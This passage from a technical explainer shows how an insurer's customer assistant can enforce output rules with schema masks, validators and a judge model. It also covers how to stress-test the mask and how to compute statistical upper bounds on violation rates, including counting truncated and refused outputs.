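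If no mask is used during decoding, training needs a reward for validity alongside the other rewards. *RL-Struct* (2025) found that removing the validity reward sharply lowered the share of correct JSON, while removing a separate reward for structure led to missing fields.

### The insurer's assistant, assembled

Even when a mask enforces a schema perfectly, the model still chooses the contents, and they can be wrong. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, had four open models convert 300 restaurant orders to JSON. With the provider's schema feature on, every output was valid, but the share of fully correct orders ranged from 2 to 81 percent. One model accepted an order for satay noodles from a customer who had just mentioned a peanut allergy. The menu was small and the orders were synthetic, so these percentages aren't estimates of accuracy in a real restaurant.

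Li recommends four layers: a strict format, a check against the business's own data and safety rules, a refusal to act when that check fails, and a log of each output and the checker's decision. The insurer's assistant could use the same layers.

| Requirement | Enforcement | If a check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fields and format of the record | Schema mask, then a separate validator | Try again once, then pass the claim to an employee |
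| Correct claim number and amount | Ordinary code, using the claims database | Ask the customer, and don't act on the record |
| "This is not financial advice" | Ordinary code adds the text | Don't send the message |
| No "guaranteed" | Mask, then a search of the whole reply | Write a new message, up to three times |
| No promises in other words | System prompt, training if needed, then a judge | Write a new message, up to three times |
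| Clear and relevant answers | System prompt and training | Employees review a sample and improve the training data |

If three messages fail, the software sends a fixed text that the lawyers have approved, such as "A colleague will contact you about your claim". Retries need random sampling and help only with errors that a check can detect. Ray notes that retrying after a parsing failure can fix invalid JSON but not a wrong answer in valid JSON.

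The model should write only what ordinary code can't look up. If the database holds the claim's status, the program can copy it into the record. The record has no free-text field, so the word "guaranteed" can't appear there.

The program has to search for "guaranteed" last, after it has inserted names and fixed text. The search will then stop every reply to a customer whose firm is called Guaranteed Roofing. An employee can handle that customer, or the lawyers can approve an exception for the name.

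The insurer can delay training the model until the system prompt has proved inadequate. By then it will have training data, because each rejected message and its accepted replacement form a preference pair. Paech and colleagues similarly turned their sampler's corrections into training data.

Using the judge requires enough staff to review the messages it stops. Suppose 1 percent of messages contain a promise, and the judge catches 95 percent of those but also stops 2 percent of harmless messages. Out of 10,000 messages a day, it would stop 95 promises and 198 harmless messages, and let 5 promises through. If employees had to review every stopped message, about two thirds of the messages they reviewed would be harmless.

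### Testing the mask

Thousands of ordinary replies are a poor test of a mask, because a well-trained model rarely tries to break the rule. The insurer should instead feed the engine texts likely to expose errors, one token at a time, as Geng and colleagues did in their study of engine coverage.

| Test text | Correct result | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| An amount of 5,000, the maximum | Allow | The limit is too strict |
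| An amount of 5,001 | Block | The engine ignores the limit |
| `"claim_id": "C-104"` | Block | The engine ignores the pattern |
| A record with two amounts | Block | The engine allows repeated fields |
| "guarant" + "eed", "guarantee" + "d" | Block | The ban covers only one way of dividing the word |
| "GUARANTEED" | Block | The ban misses capital letters |
| "guarantor" | Allow | The ban removes harmless words |

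If the message to the customer is a JSON field, the insurer should also test escape codes. In JSON, `\u0067` stands for the letter g, so `\u0067uaranteed` contains no banned string until the software decodes it, and the final search must run on the decoded text.

The hard constraint's guarantee doesn't depend on the model, so a tester can replace the model with a program that picks allowed tokens at random. This program can produce 100,000 records without a GPU, and a separate validator can check them all. To test the ban, the tester can add 100 to the logit of every token that would continue the forbidden word, and the mask should still block the word.

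The tester should then repeat these cases on the server that customers will use, with the same model and software versions, because a provider may enforce fewer rules on some models. Setting a short token limit will show whether the software rejects unfinished records. If the mask allows any invalid text, the insurer should fix that bug before launch, even if the model would rarely write the text.

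### Measuring what the model has learned

For learned rules, the insurer has to estimate the failure rate *p* from a sample. As with repeated tries, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent replies is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

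If a test of 3,000 replies finds no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 0.1 percent, so a million replies could still contain about 1,000 violations. The table applies the same exact method to tests with some failures.

| Violations in 3,000 replies | Upper limit, 95% confidence | Violations this allows per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 1,600 |
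| 3 | 0.26% | 2,600 |
| 10 | 0.56% | 5,600 |

Confirming a lower violation rate takes a much larger test. To show that the rate is below 0.01 percent, the insurer would need about 30,000 replies with no violations. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites 1993 work on this difficulty.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual margin of error shrinks to zero when every reply passes, which wrongly suggests certainty. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the exact method too cautious for small tests. For 3,000 clean replies, a Bayesian calculation that starts with every rate equally likely gives almost the same limit of 0.1 percent. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), with only 15 pass-or-fail results, the Wilson interval contained the true rate 96 percent of the time,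 while the bootstrap, a common resampling method, did so 69 percent of the time.

All these methods assume that the replies are independent. If the insurer collects ten replies to each of 300 messages, and a message that causes one violation causes ten, the test contains only 300 independent results and the limit is 1 percent.

The limit also applies only to the kind of input in the test. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports 604 successes in 604 attempts at writing engineering models. It puts the failure rate below about 0.5 percent, but only for the tested mixture of prompts and language models. The insurer should therefore test separate samples of ordinary messages, messages that ask whether payment is certain, and messages in each language it serves. It should also test hostile messages separately and apply the repeated-tries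 formula from the previous section to the result.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) adds that a test can miss failures because it covers far fewer replies than real use. If the true violation rate is 1 in 10,000, a test of 3,000 replies has a 74 percent chance of finding no violations. At 10,000 replies a day, the insurer would see about one violation daily.

The insurer should fix the sample size and the pass mark before testing, and test with new messages after each repair. A model with a true violation rate of 0.1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing a 3,000-reply test that allows no violations. If the insurer repeated the test 20 times without improving the model, the chance of at least one pass would be 64 percent.

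People or a different judge should score the test for reworded promises. The assistant's own judge has already blocked every promise it can recognize, so it would find almost none in the remaining messages. Other scorers also miss some promises. If they catch only half, the upper limit on the promise rate, given 3,000 replies with no promises found, doubles to 0.2 percent.

### Counting every outcome

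A compliance rate can look better than it is if the tester leaves out replies that never finished. Suppose the insurer requests 3,000 records and gets these results:

| Outcome | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct | 2,835 | 94.5% |
| Valid, with a wrong value | 120 | 4.0% |
| Invalid, although generation finished | 0 | 0% |
| Cut off at the token limit | 30 | 1.0% |
| Refused | 15 | 0.5% |

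All 2,955 finished records are valid, so the mask worked. But the software received no usable record for 1.5 percent of the requests, and it would have accepted records with wrong values for another 4 percent.

Wrong values are often the largest group of errors. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, even models whose outputs matched the schema more than 97 percent of the time got 17 to 31 percent of the values wrong. *LLMStructBench* (2026), which tests data extraction from emails, also scores validity and accuracy separately, because a change in the prompt can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. The insurer should compare both scores whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the schema or the mask engine.
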